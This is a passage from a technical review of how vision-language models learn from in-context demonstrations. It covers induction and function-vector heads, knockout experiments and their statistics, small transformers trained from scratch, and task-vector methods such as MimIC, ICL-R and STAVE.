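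Wang, Hu and Jiang then used the important heads to find neurons that depend on them. Switching off the top 1% of neurons lowered question-answering performance by 27.3% in LLaVA-1.5 and 36.5% in Qwen2.5-VL, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by at most 2.5%. Neurons that several tasks shared usually mattered more than neurons specific to one task, so much of what a knockout finds is not specific to the task being tested. Finding the components that carry a particular task requires a method that cancels what the tasks have in common, as causal mediation does when the uninformative prompt keeps everything except the rule.

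Some attention heads in vision-language models are specialised. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used causal mediation to compare locating an object with classifying it. A handful of heads accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the two tasks relied on different heads. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) found some heads that attend mainly to image tokens, some mainly to text, and some to both.

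Some heads also keep their role when developers turn a language model into a vision-language model. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend from a question to the one relevant passage or picture in a very long prompt. Of the 58 top heads for text in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were already among the top heads in Qwen3-8B, the related text-only model. The heads for finding text only partly overlapped with those for finding pictures. Knocking out both kinds lowered the score on questions about slides from 71.2% to 8.9%, while knocking out random heads lowered it to 52.6%.

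These heads find the evidence needed to answer the question, but they don't carry a rule. Still, they make it plausible that the text model's heads for inferring tasks also survive vision training, as the transfer of states from Vicuna and Mistral already suggested. Researchers could check this by running causal mediation on the same written demonstrations before and after that training.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

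An induction head can also produce the right answer after demonstrations by copying it from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 text models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified function-vector heads by causal mediation. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

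The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. Yet the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly for function-vector score.

This correlation can make the results of a knockout experiment misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, performance with ten demonstrations fell more than when they removed random heads. But some of those induction heads also had high function-vector scores. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt performance no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt performance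 greatly.

Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. Earlier researchers measured in-context learning this way, which explains much of the disagreement about which heads matter. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three further models. Two of them, one that grew deeper during training and one that reuses its layers, relied more on induction heads than the third, an ordinary model, so how much a model relies on these heads depends partly on its design.

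Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. The researchers speculate that simple copying may help a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

Induction heads are harder to distinguish from function-vector heads when the prompt contains pictures. The usual test for induction heads relies on exact repetition, and two photographs of lemons don't produce the same tokens. A useful head would have to match them by what they show. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes related heads in text models, which copy whole concepts spanning several tokens. De Senneville and colleagues counted induction heads in a vision-language model but did not compare them with function-vector heads. Knocking out induction heads in such a model would not show which kind matters unless the experiment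 left the function-vector heads intact.

### Recognising the labels and choosing among them

Yang, Cho and Inoue divide the heads of text models into recognition heads, which raise the scores of all the candidate labels, and learning heads, which raise the right label's score relative to the others. In the code where "7" stands for yellow things and "4" for red things, the right label for a tomato is "4". A head that raises the score of "7" by 2.0 and of "4" by 2.2 is mainly a recognition head, while one that lowers "7" by 0.5 and raises "4" by 1.0 is a learning head.

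A head's recognition score was the size of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by the label words. Its learning score was how much of that part points towards the right label and away from the wrong ones. In Llama3-8B, on seven text classification datasets, knocking out the top 3% of heads by recognition score cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. With the top 3% by learning score knocked out instead, the model still mostly gave valid labels, with that share falling by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

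Recognition heads also attended more to the demonstration labels, while learning heads attended more to the query. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, but the learning heads varied. This would make recognition heads easier to locate once and reuse, but they are also less specific to any one task.

Induction heads mostly resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Removing them seriously hurt performance. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Yang, Cho and Inoue did not spare other kinds of heads when they removed induction heads, and the answers to their classification tasks appear in the prompt, so copying is more useful.

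Whether recognition heads or learning heads made the better task vector depended on the task. In classification, adding the outputs of recognition heads to a prompt without demonstrations raised accuracy to about the level with demonstrations, while learning heads helped less. When the model had to write a film review with a given sentiment, learning heads worked better.

No one appears to have published a test of these splits on prompts with pictures. The splits include function-vector versus induction heads, recognition versus learning heads, and Opiełka and colleagues' split between heads with causal effects and heads that are insensitive to format.

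Prompts with arbitrary labels are among the few where open vision-language models clearly learn from pictures, and the split between recognition and learning matters for any future search that uses them. The learning head from the tomato example would do the reverse for a banana, raising "7" by 1.0 and lowering "4" by 0.5. Averaged over both queries, its output raises each label by 0.25, so inserting that average can't help the model choose between them. The recognition head promotes both labels even when the demonstrations are shuffled, so replacing its output changes little either. Causal mediation could therefore give both heads a low score although the model needs both. The method could still find a head that carries the code itself in a form that doesn't depend on the query, provided that the code is the same in all the averaged prompts.

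## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers can retrain a two-layer transformer dozens of times to find out which part of its training produced a particular attention head, but they can't do this with a production model. They choose all of the small model's training data, so they know which kinds of input it was never trained on. They can change one property of the data or switch off one head from the start of training, and repeat each run to rule out chance.

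*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads account for most in-context learning. It supports this with knockouts and reverse engineering in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models is more limited and consists mainly of correlations.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on handwritten characters whose labels changed from one sequence to the next. All eight heads in its second layer came to behave somewhat like induction heads. To find out whether the model needed more than one, the researchers retrained it with only one of the eight active, for each head in turn. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly, which experiments on the finished model alone could not have shown.

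### How the induction circuit copies a label

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a prompt contains a picture of a lemon, the label "Rud", a picture of a cherry, the label "Baz" and a new picture of a lemon, and that each picture takes up only one token. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, breaks the process into four operations:

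1. In the first layer, a previous-token head makes each label attend to the token just before it. It uses only position, so it works for any picture.
2. The head writes the picture's content into the label's hidden state, in directions that the label's own content doesn't occupy. The state at "Rud" now contains both "Rud" and the lemon.
3. In the second layer, the induction head compares the query picture with the picture content stored at each label. The new lemon matches the content stored at "Rud".
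4. The induction head copies "Rud" to the query's position, and the model gives it as the answer.

If $b_j$ is the picture content stored at label $j$ and $x_q$ is the query picture, the weight on that label is roughly

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, b_j \cdot x_q}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\, b_m \cdot x_q}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the head favours the best match. Let the stored lemon be (1, 0), the stored cherry (0, 1) and the new lemon (0.9, 0.1). The dot products are 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, "Rud" gets 98% of the attention that goes to the two labels, and with $\beta = 1$ it gets only 69%.

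Reddy built a simplified model whose attention had only two adjustable parameters, $\beta$ and the strength of the previous-token step. Combined with a classifier, this model reproduced how the full two-layer network's learning depended on its training data.

### Two artificial modalities

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, extended Reddy's task to two kinds of input. Both are random vectors, one kind with 64 numbers and the other with 32. The longer vectors play the role of text and the shorter ones the role of images, so "word vectors" and "picture vectors" are convenient names for them. Each class has an average vector $\mu$, and each example adds some noise $\eta$ to it:

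$$x = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

A prompt contains eight examples, each made up of a word vector, a picture vector and a label, in that order. It ends with a word vector and a picture vector from one of the classes in the examples, and the model has to give the label. The test prompts use either new classes or familiar classes with their labels swapped, so the model can't answer correctly by recalling labels memorised in training.

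Random vectors may be an adequate substitute for photographs in studying the matching step, even though they are much simpler. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found that heads trained to match and copy random vectors transferred to classifying handwritten characters.

The training had two stages, like that of most vision-language models. Huang and colleagues first trained the transformer on word vectors and labels alone. They then added a small network that maps picture vectors into the space of the word vectors, much as a connector does, and trained the two together.

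A model can also do well in training by memorising which label belongs to which class. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) showed that models learn from context instead when the training data has many rare classes and items that appear in clusters. In the two-stage experiment, Huang and colleagues first trained the model on 8,192 classes of word vectors. Training on 256 classes of picture vectors was then enough for about 97% accuracy, with each class appearing four times in a prompt. They conclude that training on word vectors builds the copying circuit, and that the picture vectors then only have to become distinguishable to it.

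The pattern reversed when they trained a new model on both kinds of vector from the start. With 2,048 or 4,096 picture classes, accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.59, however many word classes there were. That is barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, since the eight examples contain only two classes, each appearing four times. With 8,192 picture classes, accuracy rose to between 0.88 and 0.96. The researchers attribute the reversal to the layout of the prompt. The label comes directly after the picture vector, so the simplest previous-token head copies the picture vector and not the word vector. Training with the two vectors in the opposite order would test this explanation.

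The models therefore need fewer image classes because of the training order and the prompt layout, not because of anything special about images. This result is still relevant to real vision-language models, since most of them start as language models.

The evidence from real photographs is weaker. When photographs from only 16 classes replaced the picture vectors, accuracy reached about 0.58. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that few classes are enough here too, but if these prompts also contained two classes each, guessing between the two labels would give an accuracy of 0.50.

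Position encoding also mattered. Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on position. Small models with these embeddings showed less distinct previous-token and induction patterns than small models with a fixed code for each position, and they needed more varied training data to learn in context. A faint pattern on an attention map therefore doesn't rule out an induction circuit.

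### Measuring the heads and switching them off

To follow the circuit during training, Huang and colleagues measured both of its parts. If $w_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $n$ the length of the prompt, $q$ the last position, and $P$ the set of labels that belong to the query's class, then

$$\text{previous-token strength} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} w_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad \text{induction strength} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{j \in P} w_{qj}$$

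Induction strength is an average, so with four matching labels it can't exceed 0.25. The researchers also recorded how often the model answered with any label from the prompt.

While the model trained on word vectors alone, its accuracy correlated with previous-token strength in the first layer (0.72) and induction strength in the second (0.61). After picture vectors were introduced, induction strength became the best predictor (0.70). The correlation between accuracy and the model's tendency to answer with any label from the prompt fell from 0.65 to 0.02, because by then the model nearly always did so. The picture stage thus seems to have helped the model choose the right label, after it had already learned to copy labels from the prompt.

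A knockout tests whether the model needs these heads, which the correlations don't show. Researchers first rank the heads by a measure such as induction strength. They then run the model on test prompts with the top-ranked heads switched off, or with their output replaced by its average over other text. They compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

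Huang and colleagues set the attention of the strongest previous-token head or the strongest induction head to zero. In a separate test, they left the heads alone and replaced all the vectors of one kind with zeros. The accuracies were as follows:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.970 |
| Previous-token head switched off | 0.199 |
| Induction head switched off | 0.062 |
| Picture vectors set to zero | 0.336 |
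| Word vectors set to zero | 0.063 |

Random guessing among the 16 possible labels scores 0.0625. Switching off the induction head therefore left the model with no useful information about the labels in the prompt, as expected if that head was the only route from the labels to the answer.

The result for the previous-token head is harder to explain. Without that head, the induction head has no picture content to compare with the query, but it could still copy a label at random. With two classes in the prompt, the model would then be correct about half the time. Its accuracy was 0.199, so the knockout must have disrupted more than the matching.

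Huang and colleagues take the tests with blanked vectors as proof that the model combines both kinds of input. However, the zeros were unfamiliar to the model and may have caused part of the drop in its score. With the picture vectors blanked, the model again scored below 0.50, the score expected from guessing between the two labels. A better test would pair a word vector from one class with a picture vector from the other in the query and check which label the model gives.

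The score with blanked word vectors also fits poorly with the measured circuit. Once the inputs included picture vectors, previous-token strength still predicted accuracy well, and attention to the token two places back predicted it less well. The researchers conclude that the model still copied from one place back, which for a label is the picture vector. If the labels store picture content, matching on pictures alone should work, yet accuracy with the word vectors blanked was at chance. This condition is also the most like the lemon prompt, where only a picture comes before each label. The small model can't do the task in that form, although it might have learned to if its training had included such prompts.

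Knockouts can also miss heads that matter. In the model that Singh and colleagues trained, switching off the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the other heads could together replace it. Switching off any other head had almost no effect. When the other seven heads in the strongest head's layer were all switched off, the model still reached 98% accuracy.

### The check on Qwen2.5-VL-3B

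Huang and colleagues then looked for the same circuit in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 576 attention heads in 36 layers. They used the Open-MI task from *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024). The demonstrations give invented names such as "dax" and "perpo" to two kinds of object in photographs, and the model has to name the object in a new photograph.

They ranked the heads on 16 of these prompts. They also ranked the heads of Qwen2.5-3B, the text-only model from which the vision-language model was built, on 50 prompts with each object's real name in place of its photograph. Four of the top five previous-token heads in the vision-language model were among the text model's top ten, and seven of the top ten were among its top 20. Ten heads picked at random would have about a one in three chance of including any of those 20. This is good evidence that previous-token heads persist through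 training on images, as heads that search long prompts for evidence also appear to do.

Finally, they switched off the top five heads of each kind and tested the model on 50 new queries:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Top five previous-token heads | 0.65 |
| Top five induction heads | 0.58 |
| Both groups | 0.56 |
| Guessing between the two names | 0.50 |

With so few queries, luck has a large effect. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ queries is

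$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.062 for the unmodified model and 0.070 for the model without its top induction heads. The 95% ranges are about 0.62 to 0.86 and 0.44 to 0.72. The unmodified model almost certainly does better than guessing. But the scores under the three knockouts are too close together to show which group of heads matters more, and 0.56 is compatible with any true accuracy from 0.42 to 0.70.

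The overlapping ranges don't settle whether the induction heads matter at all, because both scores come from the same queries. Right answers fell from 37 to 29. If eight answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If eleven became wrong and three became right, the figure would be about 6%. Huang and colleagues give only the totals. The drop is probably real, but the test is too small to show how large it is.

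An accuracy of 0.65 on 50 queries would mean 32.5 right answers, so it must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of queries. In a comparison of model sizes, the same study reports an accuracy of 58.75% on Open-MI for the unmodified model, about as low as the score without the induction heads. The two tests may have used different numbers of demonstrations, but the baseline clearly varies a lot.

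#### What a control would add

The study reports no knockout of random heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran this control in two text models, choosing the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. In one task, the models had to tell whether four letters follow a repeating pattern such as "X H X H". With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, while removing 1% of heads at random lowered it to 85.9%.

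Crosbie and Shutova also left the induction heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing this attention pattern.

Five heads are about 0.9% of those in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In ten comparisons on Llama-3-8B, removing 1% of heads at random lowered scores by between 0.1 and 5.8 points. If the effect is similar in Qwen, removing heads at random would explain little of the 16-point drop from removing induction heads but possibly much of the 9-point drop from removing previous-token heads.

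*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) already reports a test of this kind on a model that combines speech and text. Half of the model's top 50 induction heads for speech were also among its top 50 for text. Knocking out either group hurt in-context learning much more than knocking out random heads.

Even with such a control, the heads in Qwen might not all be induction heads. Huang and colleagues ranked them by how strongly the last token attends to the labels, but function-vector heads also attend mainly to labels. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model (70 million parameters), both kinds of head mattered about equally for learning from demonstrations, but function-vector heads mattered more as models grew. A two-layer model may therefore exaggerate the role of induction heads.

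#### Differences from the small model

In the small model, switching off the induction head reduced accuracy to chance among all 16 labels. In Qwen, accuracy stayed above 0.50, the chance level for choosing between the two names in the prompt. Qwen could have written anything, so it must still have answered with one of those names most of the time. Other heads evidently still carried information about which names were possible.

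The circuit also needs an extra step in Qwen, because a photograph takes up many tokens and the token just before a label usually belongs to the text of the prompt. A previous-token head can copy the picture's content from that token only if earlier layers have already moved it there. De Senneville and colleagues found such a step in Ministral 3, where the colon before each label held a compressed description of the picture.

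Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100 Open-MI prompts. Induction strength rose with accuracy, while previous-token strength hardly changed and the model always answered with a name from the prompt. This matches the picture stage in the small model, but the evidence is again only a correlation, and each accuracy measurement used only 16 prompts.

They call the fine-tuning result "a strong end-to-end test" at production scale, but when discussing the study's limits they describe the link to large models as qualitative and not fully verified. They add that random vectors probably understate how hard it is to align real images with text, and that their measures of head strength don't capture everything a larger model computes.

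### Tasks that copying can't solve

The induction circuit can handle any assignment of labels without a summary of the task, as long as the prompt contains an example similar to the query. In the prompt with "Rud" and "Baz", the model stores the link between lemons and "Rud" at the label "Rud", and the link between cherries and "Baz" at "Baz". The induction head compares the query with both and copies one label. If the labels were swapped, the same heads would work the same way, and only the stored links would differ.

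A model could therefore learn arbitrary labels perfectly without any single hidden state representing the code. Replacing the state at the answer position could transfer the label the model has just copied, but not the ability to label a different picture. Knocking out the induction heads would ruin the answers, even though those heads only look up labels and don't store the code.

A model can't answer the original lemon prompt by copying, because "green" isn't among the prompt's labels. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on problems of this kind. They used three tasks, each of which assigns one of 32 labels to each of 64 classes of item. A prompt gives four items with their labels under one task, then asks for the label of an item from a different class. The model has to infer the task from the four pairs, then use what it memorised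 about that task in training.

A two-layer model learned this in three phases:

| Phase | What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query alone | 30–40% |
| 2 | The query and the demonstration labels | about 75% |
| 3 | The query and the pairs of items and labels | 100% |

In the last phase, the first layer joined each item to its label, as a previous-token head does. The second layer collected information from all the labels, and a small network after it produced the answer. The circuit shares its first half with the induction circuit, but it doesn't copy a label at the end. So a high previous-token score isn't enough to tell which of the two circuits a model uses.

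The second phase resembles what Pan and colleagues call task recognition, because the model uses the labels but not their pairing with items. In a simplified version with two tasks, Minegishi and colleagues traced the improvement to a process of elimination. No class appeared twice in a prompt, and each class had its own label, so a label already in the prompt couldn't be the answer. If one of the query's two possible labels appeared in the prompt, the other had to be correct.

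The model in these experiments only has to choose among three tasks already in its weights. In *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026) analyse a problem in which each prompt has its own rule. Every example has a hidden number $u$. The model receives two noisy vectors that depend on $u$, one for each modality, and an answer $y = \zeta u$. Both the multiplier $\zeta$ and the way the vectors depend on $u$ change from prompt to prompt. If $\zeta$ is 3, examples with $u = 1$ and $u = 2$ have the answers 3 and 6, and the correct answer for a query with $u = 1.5$ is 4.5, which the model can't copy from anywhere.

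They proved that no single attention layer, whatever its weights, can approach the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows. The statistics of the inputs change with every prompt, and one layer with fixed weights can't correct for all of them. A deeper network that repeatedly compares its working state with the original inputs can reach the best prediction. The proof covers a simplified form of attention, and unlike ordinary vision-language models, the deeper network feeds the raw inputs into every layer.

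## Vectors that replace the demonstrations

A model that works out a rule from demonstrations has to do so again for every new query, which takes a lot of time and memory when the demonstrations contain pictures. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, using Idefics2 on VQAv2 questions. Adding 32 demonstrations lengthened the prompt from 128 to 3,717 tokens, increased the time to the first token of the answer from 98 milliseconds to almost six seconds, and raised peak memory use from 16.5 to 68.7 GiB. Engineers would therefore like to process the demonstrations once, store their effect as a small set of activations, and insert these into the model for each new query.

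Replacing demonstrations with stored activations can also help locate the task inside the model, because the replacement works only if the activations contain usable information about the task. But most of these methods also train something on labeled examples, and training can add information that the demonstrations didn't supply. A method's success is therefore weaker evidence of what the model had already computed when the method relies more on training.

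### Averaged outputs and a search for places to put them

*Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies MAE-VQGAN, a model that handles only images. The model's prompt is a single picture divided into quarters. The top two quarters hold an example, such as a grey photograph and its colour version. The bottom left holds the query, and the model fills in the bottom right.

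The researchers ran 100 such prompts and averaged the outputs of every attention head for each task. They then had to choose where to insert the averages when the prompt contained no example. A site in their search is one head at one group of tokens, such as the tokens of the query. The model has 512 heads, so they couldn't try every subset. They used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error:

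1. Give each site $i$ a number $\theta_i$, which sets the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$ of using that site.
2. Draw a random set of sites with these probabilities, insert the task's averages there, and run the model on a query without an example.
3. Measure the loss $L$, which is high when the output is far from the right answer.
4. After many draws, raise $\theta_i$ for sites that tended to appear in sets with a low loss, and lower it for the others.

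The last step follows an estimate of the gradient over $n$ draws,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} L_d\,(a_{i,d} - p_i)$$

where $a_{i,d}$ is 1 if draw $d$ included site $i$ and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a site has a probability of 0.5, and the loss was 1.2 in one draw with the site and 1.8 in one draw without it. The gradient is (1.2 × 0.5 − 1.8 × 0.5)/2 = −0.15. The search moves $\theta_i$ in the opposite direction, so the site becomes more probable.

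The search scores whole sets of heads, so it can find heads that help only in combination, which causal mediation can miss. It needed only ten images with known answers per task but a lot of computation, with 32 draws per image at each of 600 steps. The table compares it with other ways of choosing sites. Higher scores are better for segmentation, which means marking the main object. The other three columns show errors, so lower is better.

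| Method | Segmentation | Brightening | Colouring | Filling a hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Averages at searched sites | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| Averages at sites from causal mediation | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Averages at random sites | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Averages at the sites that best separate tasks | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |

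The last row is the most informative about where the task is set. Hojel and colleagues scored every site by how much its output varied between tasks, divided by how much it varied within a task. The outputs of the top-scoring heads formed clear clusters by task. But inserting averages at the top-scoring sites worked no better than inserting them at random ones, so a high score did not identify good sites for setting the task.

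The random sites are an unfair comparison, since overwriting arbitrary heads also destroys information about the query. As a fairer control, the researchers ran a simpler search confined to randomly chosen layers. On segmentation it scored only 0.090. On colouring its error was 0.568, about the same as in the top-scoring layers and lower than with an example in the prompt. For colouring at least, a search could find workable sites almost anywhere.

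They also searched for one set of sites to use for all the tasks, changing only the inserted averages. This did nearly as well as searching separately for each task, which suggests that the averages determine the task. But the evidence is weaker because some queries already reveal the task, such as a photograph that is dark, grey or has a hole in it. Segmentation and a copying task, which was also included in the search, both start from ordinary photographs, so a cleaner test would be to insert each of these tasks' averages for the same photograph.

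#### The same search in vision-language models

Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, brought the method to vision-language models. They averaged each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts with four demonstrations each. They then used 100 further examples with known answers to search for the heads whose output these averages should replace. The model therefore drew on 500 examples without having any of them in its prompt.

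One benchmark was VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. VILA-1.5-8B scored 28.0% without demonstrations, 44.2% with eight and 55.2% with the inserted averages. Its corresponding scores on OK-VQA were 32.8%, 36.5% and 40.6%. The gains were smaller elsewhere. For example, Qwen-VL-7B scored 62.0% on OK-VQA with either the averages or four ordinary demonstrations.

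Another experiment casts doubt on whether the averages store what the model learns from many demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues took the activations from a single 4-shot prompt, VILA scored 57.4% on VizWiz, slightly more than with the average over 100 prompts. With four demonstrations in the prompt instead, it scored only 39.3%. If the search still used its 100 labelled examples, as in the main experiments, it may account for much of the 18-point difference. It could have found heads whose replacement helps on VizWiz for some general reason. For example, the model is instructed to reply "unanswerable" when a photograph doesn't show enough, and replacing those heads might raise the score just by making it give that answer more often.

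Other results also suggest that the inserted content is fairly general. Heads selected on VizWiz worked for OK-VQA too, with a score of 38.3% when the averages came from OK-VQA. Taking one of every four demonstrations from the other dataset lowered Qwen-VL's score by 2.2 points on VizWiz and 0.1 on OK-VQA.

In a test on flowers, the prompt kept one labelled picture from each of two species, and the model had to say which species a new picture showed. Averages from one group of species raised Qwen-VL's accuracy on other species from 55.0% to 78.1%. The averages can't have contained the other species' labels, so they must have helped with something common to all the prompts, such as comparing the pictures or answering with a letter.

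### Heads that respond most to demonstrations

Ma, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What Matters*, replaced the search for heads with a measurement. They ran each query with and without demonstrations and recorded how far the output $A$ of each head moved:

$$\Delta_{\text{head}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| A_t^{\text{with}} - A_t^{\text{without}} \right\|$$

One method selects the 64 attention heads with the largest average change across a set of queries. It groups each head's outputs from many 4-shot prompts into 16 clusters and uses REINFORCE to choose which cluster's centre to insert. Choosing the heads took 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 for the earlier search.

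For a given model and dataset, the same heads stood out whether the researchers used 100 queries or 500. This was true of both Qwen-VL-7B and Idefics2, although the heads differed between the two models and between VizWiz and OK-VQA. Ma and colleagues report that repeated runs of the earlier search selected different heads, some of which had little or no effect on the answers. The heads selected in one such run are therefore a poor guide to where the task is located, even if they work well.

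A large change doesn't show that a head is responding to the task either. Demonstrations with any labels add pictures, move the query to a later position and draw attention away from it, and a head could respond strongly to any of these effects. Measuring the change between two prompts with the same pictures but labels for different tasks would come closer to isolating task information.

The scores are percentages and show a large gain on one dataset. The first three rows come from Huang and colleagues and the last from Ma and colleagues.

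| Method | Qwen-VL, VizWiz | Qwen-VL, OK-VQA | Idefics2, VizWiz | Idefics2, OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 35.2 | 58.6 | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| Eight demonstrations | 44.3 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 52.3 |
| Averages at searched heads | 45.6 | 62.0 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| Chosen clusters at responsive heads | 58.3 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |

Ma and colleagues also report a gain on OK-VQA with Qwen-VL, but only because their own run of the earlier method scored 60.5% instead of 62.0%. The gain on VizWiz also depends on which demonstrations are used. Huang and colleagues raised their method's score from 45.6% to 58.1% by choosing better demonstrations, and the same selection raised the newer method's score to 61.9%.

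In a separate test on VizWiz, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.2% as the researchers replaced more of the responsive heads, and it fell sharply beyond about 300. Choosing among clusters at those 300 heads added another 9.1 points. Since 300 is more than a quarter of Qwen-VL's heads, the best result in this test came from intervening on many heads rather than a few specialised ones.

### Modules trained to imitate demonstrations

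Replacing a head's output with a fixed vector discards the information the head gathered about the query. Newer methods keep the output and train a correction to it. MimIC, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, starts from the same split as the task operators, in which attention to the demonstrations shrinks what a head takes from the query and adds a separate contribution. According to Ding and colleagues, MimIC adds a learned shift after attention, with a strength that depends on the query. Training makes each layer's hidden states without demonstrations resemble its hidden states with them.

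M²IV, also from 2025, adds one learned vector to the attention output of every layer and another to the output of the small network that follows. The vectors are trained on both the right answers and the output probabilities the model gives when it has demonstrations. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues include M²IV in their main comparisons, so its scores can't be compared with those of the other methods here.

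Qiu and colleagues designed their own method, ICL-R, around their four-part breakdown of what demonstrations change. Small trained modules in the attention heads adjust three things, which in simplified form give

$$\tilde{o}_t = (1 - \hat{m}_t) \sum_{s} \text{softmax}(S + \Delta S)_{ts}\,(v_s + \Delta v_{ts})$$

The term $\Delta S$ changes which of the query's own tokens the head attends to, and $\Delta v$ changes what it copies from them. The factor $1 - \hat{m}_t$ shrinks the result, because real demonstrations would have taken up part of the attention. The original weights stay frozen. During training, a copy of the model receives eight demonstrations with each query, and the modules learn to produce the right answer and to match the way attention changes the copy's hidden states. The training sets ranged from 100 to 1,000 examples.

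#### How much comes from the demonstrations

This kind of training uses information from both the known answers and the copy of the model that receives demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues separated these two sources in Idefics-9B, using 32 demonstrations. The scores are in percent.

| Training signal | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Answers and a copy without demonstrations | 52.7 | 45.8 |
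| A copy with demonstrations only | 55.9 | 47.2 |
| Answers and a copy with demonstrations | 57.1 | 50.6 |

Giving demonstrations to the copy added 4.4 points on VQAv2 and 4.9 on OK-VQA, so the hidden states that demonstrations produce contain something useful that the modules can learn, though it may not be the rule of the task. Giving the copy demonstrations with shuffled answers would show how much of this gain depends on correct question-answer pairs.

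Other results suggest that the modules don't closely reproduce the effect of demonstrations. With Idefics2 on VQAv2, accuracy with real demonstrations dropped sharply beyond 16. Yet ICL-R's scores varied by only 0.125 points whether it was trained from 4, 32 or 48 demonstrations. At 32, it scored more than 22 points higher than the model it was meant to imitate. A faithful imitation would have copied the decline, so the known answers must have strongly influenced the result.

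The researchers also compared the change the modules caused in each head with the change real demonstrations caused. With all the corrections active, the two changes pointed in broadly similar directions across many layers and heads. They agreed less consistently when only the attention correction or only the value correction was active. This fits an effect spread through the model, but the method places modules throughout the attention layers, so it can't show whether modules in fewer places would have been enough.

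When Ding and colleagues gave LLaVA-Interleave one ordinary captioning demonstration while MimIC's trained modules were active, its caption score fell from 134.6 to 3.3. Idefics2's score barely changed in the same test, going from 140.4 to 139.3. MimIC therefore made LLaVA-Interleave caption well without putting it into a state that works with actual demonstrations. The effects of the modules and the demonstration may have added up and overshot.

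### Two vectors at the input

Ding and colleagues' own method, STAVE, leaves the layers alone and changes only the token embeddings that enter the language model. One trained vector $r$ goes to the last token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". Another vector $c$ goes to most of the remaining tokens, including those of the query picture. The new embeddings are

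$$\tilde{e}_t = e_t + \frac{r}{\sqrt{N_r}} \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde{e}_t = e_t + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N_c}}$$

where $N_r$ and $N_c$ count the tokens that receive each vector. In Idefics2 the two vectors have 8,192 numbers together, compared with about 263,000 for MimIC. The researchers trained them on 1,000 examples with known answers, each in one version with demonstrations and one without.

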